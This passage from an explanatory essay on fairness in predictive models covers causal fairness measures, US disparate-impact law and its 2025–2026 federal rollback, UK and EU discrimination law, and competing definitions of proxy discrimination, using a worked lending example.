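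Comparing people with the same critical features is the obvious way to measure the remainder, and it works for the lender's original numbers. Among applicants who earn 40, the share living in the South is 80 percent in the second group and 40 percent in the first. Their average forecasts therefore differ by $6 \times 0.4 = 2.4$ points, which equals the effect of the housing route.

The comparison can also miss a disparity. Suppose an employer shows a job advertisement to men whose coding skills are above the median and to women whose skills are below it. Half of each sex sees the advertisement, so the rates are equal, but the skilled women never see it. Conversely, holding a feature fixed can create an association between group and decision even when the model is counterfactually fair. Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a good measure should have, including being zero for a counterfactually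 fair model, detecting hidden disparities like the one in the advertisement example, and never rising when another feature becomes exempt. They prove that no measure calculated from the data alone can have all six. Their own measure has all six, but it requires the true causal model.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that checking whether a causal route passes through the critical features isn't enough. Suppose a critical test result is a person's group scrambled by a coin toss, and a non-critical feature records the toss. Neither feature reveals the group by itself, but a model with both can recover the group and decide by it alone. The only route from group to decision runs through the test result, which is exempt, so a rule based on routes would exempt the whole disparity. They count the disparity as non-exempt because it also depends on the non-critical feature.

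### When the rule requires a lottery

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines how decisions that satisfy causal definitions of fairness affect the people subject to them. It uses a hypothetical pool of 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups. In this example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score. It wants more of its admitted students to graduate and also values admitting members of the disadvantaged group.

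Suppose the college objects to the route from race through opportunities to test scores, because scores may reflect access to coaching. Path-specific fairness requires

$$E[D_{\Pi,A,a'} \mid W] = E[D \mid W]$$

Here $D$ is the admission decision, $\Pi$ is the set of forbidden routes, and the left side is the average decision after changing race to $a'$ along those routes only. $W$ is the information that defines which applicants to compare. If $W$ includes everything the college sees, the best policy that satisfies the rule admits every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score.

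The proof starts with the applicants who have the best chance of admission, say 90 percent. The rule requires that their average chance also be 90 percent after the change of race. If the change could give them any test score, this average includes the chances at every score in the other group. None of those chances exceeds 90 percent, so they must all equal it. Applying the rule to everyone else then gives them 90 percent too. The number of places at the college limits how high this shared chance can be. Adding the applicant's age, if race doesn't affect it, would let the college treat applicants differently, but only by age.

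The argument holds only if the gap between actual and counterfactual scores differs from applicant to applicant. If race lowered every disadvantaged applicant's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the rule by lowering that group's cutoff by that amount. The lender's equation $X = U - 10A$ has this form, so the lender could approve first-group applicants who earn at least 50 and second-group applicants who earn at least 40. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, which seems right for both test scores and incomes.

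A broader theorem covers several definitions, including one that requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted. For almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of these definitions, every decision-maker considered would prefer the same feasible alternative. In the college example, the alternative produces more graduates and admits more disadvantaged students. The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on whom to prefer within each group and differ only in how much they value diversity. It also assumes that large numbers of applicants don't have exactly the same value to the college.

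A defender of causal fairness can reply that most exact constraints, causal or not, lead to policies that could be improved on. The policies that nobody can improve on form a narrow set, and policies that meet a separate requirement usually fall outside it. The same result holds for ordinary equalized odds, which involves no causal diagram, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, or cover rules that keep an unfair effect small without eliminating it. Nabi and Shpitser's method allows such rules, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains.

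One could also object on moral grounds that the better policies in the theorem choose a separate cutoff for each racial group. Better totals won't persuade someone who thinks applicants have a right to face the same cutoff. But a defender of counterfactual fairness can't easily make this objection, because counterfactual fairness can itself require separate cutoffs, as it does for the lender. The lottery result seems more damaging, since few people who object to biased tests want a college to ignore preparation altogether.

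### Learning without a diagram

All these methods need a causal diagram. Robertson and colleagues designed FairPFN to work without one. They trained a neural network on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. Each model produced a dataset in which a protected attribute affected the other variables, and a second set of outcomes with the attribute's outgoing arrows cut. The network learned to predict these outcomes from the dataset. A user gives it a new dataset and identifies the protected attribute, and it predicts outcomes without that attribute's influence.

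In 40 percent of 600 synthetic datasets with known answers, no competing method beat the method on both accuracy and fairness. Some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. When the method failed, it could leave the protected attribute with an average effect of up to 0.2 in either direction, mainly in datasets with fewer than 250 cases. On real law school and census income data, it reduced that average effect below 0.01 while staying about as accurate as an ordinary model. The largest change for any individual was under 0.05 in the law school data and 0.2 in the census data.

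Those two real-data tests still relied on assumed causal diagrams, which Robertson and colleagues used to calculate what would have happened to each person. Different causal models can produce identical data, and FairPFN doesn't solve this problem. It favours explanations resembling its random training examples, and a lender has no particular reason to think its applicants resemble them. If an unseen factor affects both the protected attribute and the outcome, FairPFN reverts to an ordinary classifier. In the law school data, removing the influence of race made its predictions more closely related to sex.

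FairPFN currently removes the protected attribute's total effect, so a lender that considers the effect through income acceptable can't use it to remove only the other effects. Robertson and colleagues suggest extending it to path-specific effects, for instance to keep the biological effects of sex in a diagnosis while removing the social ones. Somebody would still have to decide which effects to keep, and *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) suggests consulting policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

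Software might one day find the causal arrows reliably, but that wouldn't settle which routes a decision may rely on. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an American employment case, race affected performance on aptitude tests, and the tests affected who got better jobs. The causal diagram has the same shape as the one for Berkeley admissions, with the tests in place of the department. Bickel and his colleagues treated the department as an explanation that cleared the admissions committees of bias. But Dutta and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the tests weren't related to the job.

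## What does discrimination law forbid a model to use?

Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, American law has recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled against an employer whose tests had little to do with the job, even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

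The ban on disparate treatment partly limits which inputs the lender's model may use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has barred lenders from discriminating by sex since 1974 and by race since 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the Act's requirements in Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends that regulation, and its commentary says that a statistically sound credit score may use age, provided it doesn't count old age against an applicant. The score may not use any other protected attribute as a variable.

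That excludes some of the remedies computer scientists have proposed. A lender uses group membership as a variable if it adds 10 to the incomes of second-group applicants, as counterfactual fairness required, or if it gives its model the race field to narrow a gap, as in Gillis's simulation of college attendance.

### Disparity, justification, alternative

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, traces how the law developed after *Griggs*. In 1989, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that workers couldn't win just by showing that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the others were white. They had to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. The Court also left them with the burden of persuading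 a judge that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that second holding in 1991 but kept the first. An employment claim now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

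The requirement to identify a practice is hard to apply to a model that combines hundreds of features. The 1991 Act helps a little by letting a worker challenge a whole decision process if its elements can't be separated.

Suppose these steps apply to the lender that sees only zip codes and refuses everyone in the South. It approves 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so a plaintiff can easily show a disparity. The lender replies that Southerners default more often, at a rate of 18 percent compared with 12 percent.

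The plaintiff then proposes asking applicants about their savings. Suppose 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second have savings, and that 5 percent of applicants with savings default, against 25 percent of those without. (The two groups then default at 10 and 20 percent, as before.)

| | Approves only Northerners | Approves only applicants with savings |
|---|---|---|
| First group approved | 800 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |
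| Second group approved | 200 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Defaults among the 1,000 approved | 120 | 50 |

The alternative, the savings rule, has a smaller disparity and fewer defaults, so the lender should lose unless checking savings is very expensive. But the savings rule still approves the first group at three times the rate of the second. Disparate impact law permits a disparity if there is a reason for it and no other practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity, so it doesn't require demographic parity.

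The law also does not define how large a disparity has to be. Computer scientists often cite the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. It comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests. Under the guidelines, it is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap may matter, and a larger one may not if, for instance, few people applied. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise papers that present it as a legal threshold. It would also be a poor threshold, because it can miss large differences in refusal rates. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 92 percent of another, the ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but the lender refuses the second group four times as often.

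### Which laws reach effects?

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and this wording describes a result. The Court also required robust proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity.

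The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) sorts the main statutes by this test. All the laws in the table prohibit intentional discrimination.

| Law | Applies to | Does it cover unintended effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Yes, explicitly since 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment of older workers | Yes (Supreme Court, 2005) |
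| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability, including at work | Yes, in its text |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | Yes (Supreme Court, 2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of all kinds | Disputed, with no Supreme Court ruling |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Recipients of federal money | No |
| Equal protection under the Constitution | Governments | No |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute and has no comparable language about results. But a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The regulation implementing the Act relied on that history for almost fifty years.

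### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI that December. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the standard to the courts, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026).

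The CFPB's credit rule, published on 22 April 2026, went further, and Regulation B now says that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". With some exceptions, a lender may consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The commentary adds that neutral criteria are unlawful only if they serve as proxies, meaning that the lender chose or used them in order to help or harm people because of a protected attribute.

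The CFPB argues that the old regulation rested on legislative history alone, with no analysis of whether the statute's words supported it. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Even the Office of Legal Counsel had advised in 2018 that the Act could reasonably be read to cover effects. It now says that the earlier question was whether that reading was permissible, while the question today is which reading is best. On the text alone, the CFPB seems to have the better argument, but it has to discount unusually direct evidence of Congress's intent.

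Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it took effect on 21 July, and that the parties will file briefs until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) explains that these plaintiffs also object to new limits on credit programmes designed to reduce racial disparities.

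The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit law, announced in August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* adds that the commission loosened or otherwise modified obligations in three earlier settlements.

Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims in employment, so the administration has tried to narrow them. The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion says that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. The opinion doesn't change Title VII or stop workers from suing, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

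If being helpful to a business is enough, almost every feature a predictive model uses will pass the second step, because prediction is nearly always helpful. Even a zip code that predicts only because it tracks race would pass. A plaintiff could then win only by finding a better alternative.

### New Jersey's rule

Federal agencies can't change state law, and some states are taking the opposite approach. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, New York and Illinois, reaffirmed in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that they would enforce laws against unjustified effects.

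New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact regulation in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) describes the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's actual applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and mortgage lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal exists. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, that federal law forbids such choices, and that the rule therefore violates the Constitution and federal statutes. No judge had ruled when Romero reported on the suit on 4 September.

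Who bears the burden of proof at the third step is especially important for models. A plaintiff who has to find a less discriminatory alternative may not have the lender's data. If the lender instead has to rule out every alternative, even an automated search can't cover the endless list of possible models. A court could require only a reasonable search, but someone would have to decide how much searching is reasonable.

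For now, whether the zip-code model is lawful depends on which loans the lender offers and where. For car loans, federal credit rules permit the model unless the lender chose zip codes because of their link to race. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act also applies, and in New Jersey the state rule does too.

### Does liability for effects make people count by race?

The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* makes a forceful case against liability for disparate effects. Nearly every practice affects some groups more than others. The law professor Gail Heriot has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification from a real case that affects all groups equally, and says she has never had to pay. Many disparities also arise outside the institution that a plaintiff sues. The FTC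 argues that if a business can't be sure a court will accept its justification, its only reliable protection is to balance its decisions by race.

Opponents of disparate impact often cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Justice Scalia wrote separately that disparate-impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales".

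The case for liability is that rules can exclude people for no good reason even if nobody meant them to. The attorneys general add that looking at effects helps expose well-disguised intent and unconscious prejudice. The FTC replies that judges are used to seeing through pretexts. That may be true when a manager invents an excuse, but it is less reassuring for a model, because a training program has no motive to uncover and its developers may not know that a feature tracks race. Even if they find out and do nothing, this may not count as intent. Since 1979, the Supreme Court has distinguished, at least in constitutional cases, between choosing a policy because of its effect on a group and choosing it in spite of that effect.

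The lender has to compare approvals by group to discover the advantage of the savings rule, so the critics are right that the law makes it think about race. But the rule it adopts treats all applicants with savings alike. Unlike New Haven, the lender also picks its rule before anyone has applied under it. The majority in *Ricci* said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for all races.

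The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, treating even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The lender can answer that it also wanted fewer defaults. But if two models are equally accurate, choosing one for its smaller disparity looks like discrimination on this view, yet an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative can lose at the third step. The Office could reply that refusing suggests a wish to exclude, since it treats disparate impact mainly as evidence of intent. Its view still gives developers little guidance on whether they may reduce a disparity when doing so wouldn't reduce accuracy.

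Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong a justification has to be. A very demanding standard would give businesses a reason to balance by race, as the critics fear, while a very weak one would excuse almost any accurate model.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain and Europe

UK and EU law also distinguish treatment from effects, but define the two categories differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that intention is irrelevant to it, and that deleting the protected field doesn't guarantee compliance. A feature that corresponds exactly to the characteristic can also be a basis for direct discrimination. British courts have treated both pregnancy and a state retirement age that differed for men and women as corresponding to sex in this way. The lender's zip code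 isn't an exact match, since a fifth of each group lives in the part of the city associated with the other group.

UK law allows no general defence of justification for direct discrimination, though it makes specific exceptions, such as one that lets financial firms use age to price risk. A policy that favours a minority racial group discriminates directly against everyone else, so the lender's correction of 10 would probably be unlawful in Britain too. However, Sargeant and Magnusson found no UK legal guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions.

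Discrimination law can forbid the use of a characteristic even if it predicts risk accurately, as in *Test-Achats*, the ruling that ended insurance pricing by sex in the EU. An EU directive on equal treatment had let member states allow such pricing as an exception if accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception. In 2011, the European Court of Justice held that an exception with no time limit conflicted with the EU's commitment to equality between the sexes, and struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Insurers could still charge riskier drivers more, but they had to assess risk without using sex.

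Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Claimants don't have to explain why the rule disadvantages them. In Sargeant and Magnusson's example, a shop sets a minimum height so that staff can reach high shelves, and the rule excludes more women than men.

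To judge proportionality, a court asks whether the rule is suited to its aim and reasonably necessary, considers less discriminatory alternatives, and weighs the need for the rule against the harm to the group. Getting loans repaid is a legitimate aim, but the lender would struggle to show that refusing all Southerners is necessary when asking about savings works better. Because of the weighing, a British court can reject a useful rule that does too much harm, which the American three steps don't explicitly allow.

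### A legal standard in formulas

Sargeant and Magnusson try to translate UK law into terms a developer can use. They consider a feature legitimate if it belongs in the true data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the outcome. Income, employment and debts probably qualify in lending, while hair length doesn't.

They then separate a person's true risk from the model's estimate of it. The error for person $i$ is

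$$\epsilon_i = \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i) - p(y_i \mid x_i^{\text{true}})$$

where $x_i$ holds the features the model sees and $x_i^{\text{true}}$ holds those that really determine the risk. Conditional estimation parity requires the average error to be the same in every protected group among people with the same legitimate features:

$$E[\epsilon \mid x_p, x_l] = E[\epsilon \mid x_l]$$

Here $x_p$ is the protected attribute and $x_l$ the legitimate features. The idea is that developers are responsible for their models' mistakes, but not for genuine differences in risk.

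Suppose savings are the only legitimate feature in the simplified lending example and are unrelated to zip code within each group. The zip-code model's average forecast is then 13.2 percent in the first group and 16.8 percent in the second, both for people with savings and for people without.

| | True risk | Average error, first group | Average error, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 5% | 8.2 points too high | 11.8 points too high |
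| Without savings | 25% | 11.8 points too low | 8.2 points too low |

The zip-code model overstates the risk of savers in both groups, but by 3.6 points more in the second, so it fails. A model that uses savings has no average error in either group, so it passes, even though its forecasts average 10 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second. Under demographic parity, the zip-code model would rank higher because its average forecasts for the two groups are closer together.

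A useless model can also pass. If a model gives everyone 15 percent, then in both groups its estimates are 10 points too high for savers and 10 points too low for everyone else. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore also tell developers to make their models as accurate as they reasonably can.

### What the formulas leave to courts

Nobody observes a person's true risk. The lender eventually learns whether an applicant defaulted, but not whether her chance of defaulting was 5 percent or 25 percent. It can compare forecasts with default rates in large groups if it knows which features to hold fixed and has reliable records. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that courts can reason about the true process as they already reason about whether a decision was justified.

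In a Finnish case, a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. The bank's score used sex, first language, age and place of residence, and ignored his income. It gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but ordered the bank to stop using this method and backed the order with a conditional fine. It said the bank should have looked at his own income, assets and credit history instead of relying solely on statistics about other people.

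The last point can't be a complete test, because every statistical model, including one based on income, judges an applicant by how other people turned out. The problem seems to have been that the bank used crude facts about groups when much better information about the man was available.

The Tribunal also concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups, and Sargeant and Magnusson infer from this that the difference in scores was estimation error. But the Tribunal reached that conclusion partly by considering fundamental rights, not just by measuring who repaid. The "true" risk against which the formula measures the model therefore depends on a judgement about what should count. Sargeant and Magnusson likewise describe sex as outside the true process in this case because the law forbids its use. It would be clearer to say, as *Test-Achats*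 implies, that a feature can be part of the process even when the law forbids using it.

Courts also have to decide whether a feature that isn't a cause can be legitimate. Sargeant and Magnusson would let an insurer use zip codes to price flood cover, because they carry information about terrain and past flooding, but they doubt that a university could use them to judge applicants. They suggest asking whether a feature would still improve predictions if the developer had the true features. A zip code fails this test for a lender, since it adds nothing once savings are known, but it also fails for a flood insurer who knows the terrain and the history of flooding. The test therefore doesn't explain why the insurer may use zip codes as a proxy and the lender may not.

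## When is one feature a proxy for another?

People who object to using zip codes in lending often call zip code a proxy for race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that this can mean that zip code predicts race, or that a particular model uses zip code in place of race. Tschantz compares earlier definitions, which are based on statistics, causes or intentions, and concludes that no single one is correct.

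In the two-group example, zip code predicted default only because it tracked group membership. Now suppose that living in the South adds 4 percentage points of default risk within each group, perhaps because the main employer there is failing.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 applicants, 28 defaults (14%) | 800 applicants, 80 defaults (10%) |
| Second group | 800 applicants, 192 defaults (24%) | 200 applicants, 40 defaults (20%) |
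| Both groups | 1,000 applicants, 220 defaults (22%) | 1,000 applicants, 120 defaults (12%) |

A model without the group field now predicts 22 percent for the South and 12 percent for the North, instead of 18 and 12. Of the 10-point gap, 4 points come from the place itself and 6 from group membership, as before. Whether the zip code is still a proxy depends on the definition.

### Association and influence

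Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for a quantity inside the model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also affects the output. They measure the association between a quantity $X$ and an attribute $Z$ by

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once we know $Z$, and $H(X,Z)$ is the total uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when we replace one person's value of $X$ with that of someone picked at random. An auditor sets a threshold for each measure, and a quantity that exceeds both is a proxy.

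If the lender refuses everyone in the South, the zip code has an association of 0.16 with group membership and an influence of 0.5. Neither number changes when the South becomes riskier, because the test doesn't use information about who defaults.

Whether 0.16 is high depends on the thresholds, and Datta and colleagues set no general ones. For comparison, they examined the promotion rule from *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case. The rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, while its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. They also trained a model on Japanese credit applications, leaving out gender. The model's first test, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020 with gender. They note that a lender might justify asking about joblessness as a business necessity, and they leave it to human judges to decide which proxies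 are wrong.

Because the test looks inside the model, it can detect a proxy for race even when approval rates are equal. Suppose a bank approves applicants from white areas who are keen to borrow, and applicants from Black areas who are not. If half the applicants in each area are keen, approval rates are equal, but the bank has offered its loans in Black areas to people unlikely to take them. An auditor who saw only approvals by race would miss this. The test finds it because one step in the model sorts people by zip code, which predicts race.

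But a proxy criterion that ignores the target can also flag harmless features. In one of Tschantz's examples, a model uses a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The test result is associated with race and influences the prediction, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when it bears so directly on the disease.

### What remains once the group is known

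Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and whose usefulness derives "at least in part" from that effect. An analyst can check a feature by adding the protected attribute to the model and seeing whether the feature still predicts the outcome. The sickle-cell test is just as informative once the patient's race is known, so it passes this check.

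They illustrate this with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably predict nothing once the insurer knew an applicant's genetic risk. It isn't a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would probably predict equally well once the insurer knew the applicant's race.

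In the original lending example, adding the group field reduces the difference between South and North from 6 points to zero, so the zip code is a proxy. In the new version, the difference falls from 10 points to 4, so the zip code is still a proxy under the broad "at least in part" wording. But Hellman restates the definition more narrowly, requiring that a feature predict *only* because of its correlation with the protected attribute, and the zip code doesn't meet that requirement. Prince and Schwarcz's definition fits better with the broad reading, although their example, in which membership would "cease to be predictive", also fits the narrow one.

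Under the narrow reading, a lender could rule out zip code as a proxy by showing that living in the South adds even a tenth of a point of risk. Under the broad reading, a great many features would be proxies to some slight degree. It seems more useful to report that 60 percent of the zip code's predictive gap comes from group membership than to insist on classifying it as a proxy or not.

Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, proposes a legal test that treats being a proxy as a matter of degree. Suppose a bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Each accounts for half of the variation in default, but neither helps once the model includes marital status. If the bank could predict default just as well from military service, which in this example is unrelated to marital status, Fagan would require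 it to switch. If the alternative is less accurate, lawmakers could cap how much proxy power a model may have.

The result also depends on the model's other inputs. In the lender's full diagram, zip code adds no information once income and savings are known, so it is as much a proxy for money as for race. Prince and Schwarcz are concerned with protected attributes whose predictive power no permitted data can capture more directly. For example, a life insurer may have no good substitute for a genetic test, whereas a lender can ask about savings.

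### History, intention and exact correspondence

Other definitions depend on how the connection arose. Hellman proposed and then criticised the view that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. Zip code meets this condition in both versions of the lender example, because housing discrimination explains why most of the second group lives in the South.

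On the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's account, as Hellman quotes it, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does through a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group, whether or not the two are correlated now. This may also cover the extra 4 points of risk in the South, depending on what caused them. They would count if the city never built a rail link to the South because of who lived there, but not if the employer is failing because a rival invented a better product.

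In American constitutional law, the test is the decision-maker's purpose. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as treating people differently by sex only if the legislature had chosen it because of its effect on women. The 2026 federal credit rule, now under challenge in court, applies a similar test to neutral criteria.

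By this standard, a lender that added zip codes to its model because they correlate with race is using a proxy, but a lender running the same model is not if its software selected zip codes because they improved predictions.

On the strictest definition, from Datta and colleagues, $X$ is a perfect proxy for $Z$ if each can be worked out from the other without error. British courts apply a similar idea to direct discrimination, but they don't always require it to work both ways. Where men and women have different retirement ages, sex and retirement age can each be worked out from the other. Pregnancy reveals sex, but not the reverse. The lender's zip code doesn't meet either standard, because it neither reveals with certainty the trait it might stand in for nor can be worked out from that trait.

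Requiring a proxy to match a trait perfectly can produce strange results. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that laws passed after the American Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral, because not all Black Americans had been slaves. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, calls this argument bewildering, given how closely former slavery was tied to race at the time, and adds that a variable perfectly correlated with race may not exist.

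| Is the zip code a proxy for group membership? | Forecasts of 18% and 12% | Forecasts of 22% and 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong association and influence | Depends on the thresholds | Same answer |
| Predicts only because of group | Yes | No |
| Predicts partly because of group | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation due to past discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen in order to select by group | Only if the lender intended it | Only if the lender intended it |
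| Exact correspondence | No | No |

Only the narrow reading of Prince and Schwarcz changes its answer when living in the South becomes a risk in itself.

### The support group, the bank and the women's college

Hellman tests the definitions on cases where many people have firm intuitions. In the first, the law forbids life insurers from using genetic information, and an insurer's model instead uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. The ban is best treated as hypothetical. Prince and Schwarcz note that the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers health insurers and employers, while state laws on life, disability and long-term care insurance vary.

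In the second case, which Hellman calls unintentional redlining, a bank's algorithm uses zip codes to predict repayment, without any data on race, and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. In the third, a hiring system marks down graduates of the women's colleges Wellesley and Smith, although nobody programmed it to avoid women.

| | Support group | Unintentional redlining | Women's college |
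|---|---|---|---|
| Strong association and influence | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Predictive power comes from the trait | Yes | Only in part | Depends on why it predicts |
| Past discrimination | No | Yes | Plausibly |
| Intention | No | No | No |
| Exact correspondence | No | No | In one direction |

Hellman discusses how the statistical, historical and intentional definitions apply to the first two cases, and the other entries follow from applying the tests. The historical definition does not cover the support group, because people with a genetic disease and their families would seek each other's company even in a society that had always treated them well. It plausibly covers the women's colleges, which date from a time when many other colleges refused women. Under the intentional definition, none of the three cases involves a proxy, and there would be almost no proxies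 in machine learning generally.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, whether attending a women's college is a proxy for sex depends on the training data. If past managers underrated women, attendance predicts low ratings because it reveals the applicant's sex, and it would stop being predictive once the model included sex as an input. If graduates of these colleges tended to leave early for better jobs, attendance could remain predictive even with sex included.

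The influence test does badly on rare features. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 applicants, of whom 50 carry the mutation, 20 belong to the support group and 15 do both. The association is 0.18, slightly higher than for the lender's zip code. But even if the insurer refuses every member, the influence is at most 0.004, because swapping the memberships of two random applicants hardly ever changes a decision. A threshold meant to screen out trivial influences would miss a feature that determines the outcome for everyone who has it.

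If half of 10,000 job applicants are women and 20 of those women attended one of the two colleges, the association between attendance and sex is only 0.002. Attendance reveals an applicant's sex, but sex barely helps predict attendance, and the measure is high only when each predicts the other well. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way measure because, with enough features, some combination of inputs will predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way test would find proxies in most models. But their measure misses what may be the clearest proxy of the three.

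### Must the protected attribute cause the proxy?

Kilbertus and colleagues, who proposed removing the effects of proxies from predictions, define a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that a proxy need not be a descendant. The religion of an applicant's parents is a good guide to her own, but her religion didn't cause theirs. A model could rely heavily on the parents' religion, and its output would stay the same if we changed only the applicant's religion in the causal diagram.

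Tschantz has a similar example in which the proxy and the target share a cause. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could prefer applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health contributes to both this willingness and low healthcare costs, though neither causes the other.

Chockler and Halpern's other reason is more practical. Suppose a bank's system reads social media to find out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. They acknowledge that, in the world, her religion causes her to celebrate them, but the bank's model treats the holidays as a separate input, with no arrow from religion. A regulator who changed the religion field and reran the model would see no effect, because the posts would stay the same. An auditor therefore can't find religion's descendants by examining the bank's model alone, though this doesn't show that defining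 proxies as descendants is wrong.

They would instead have a regulator check whether the disallowed inputs reveal anything about a sensitive attribute beyond what the allowed inputs reveal. In simplified form, an input $Y$ passes if

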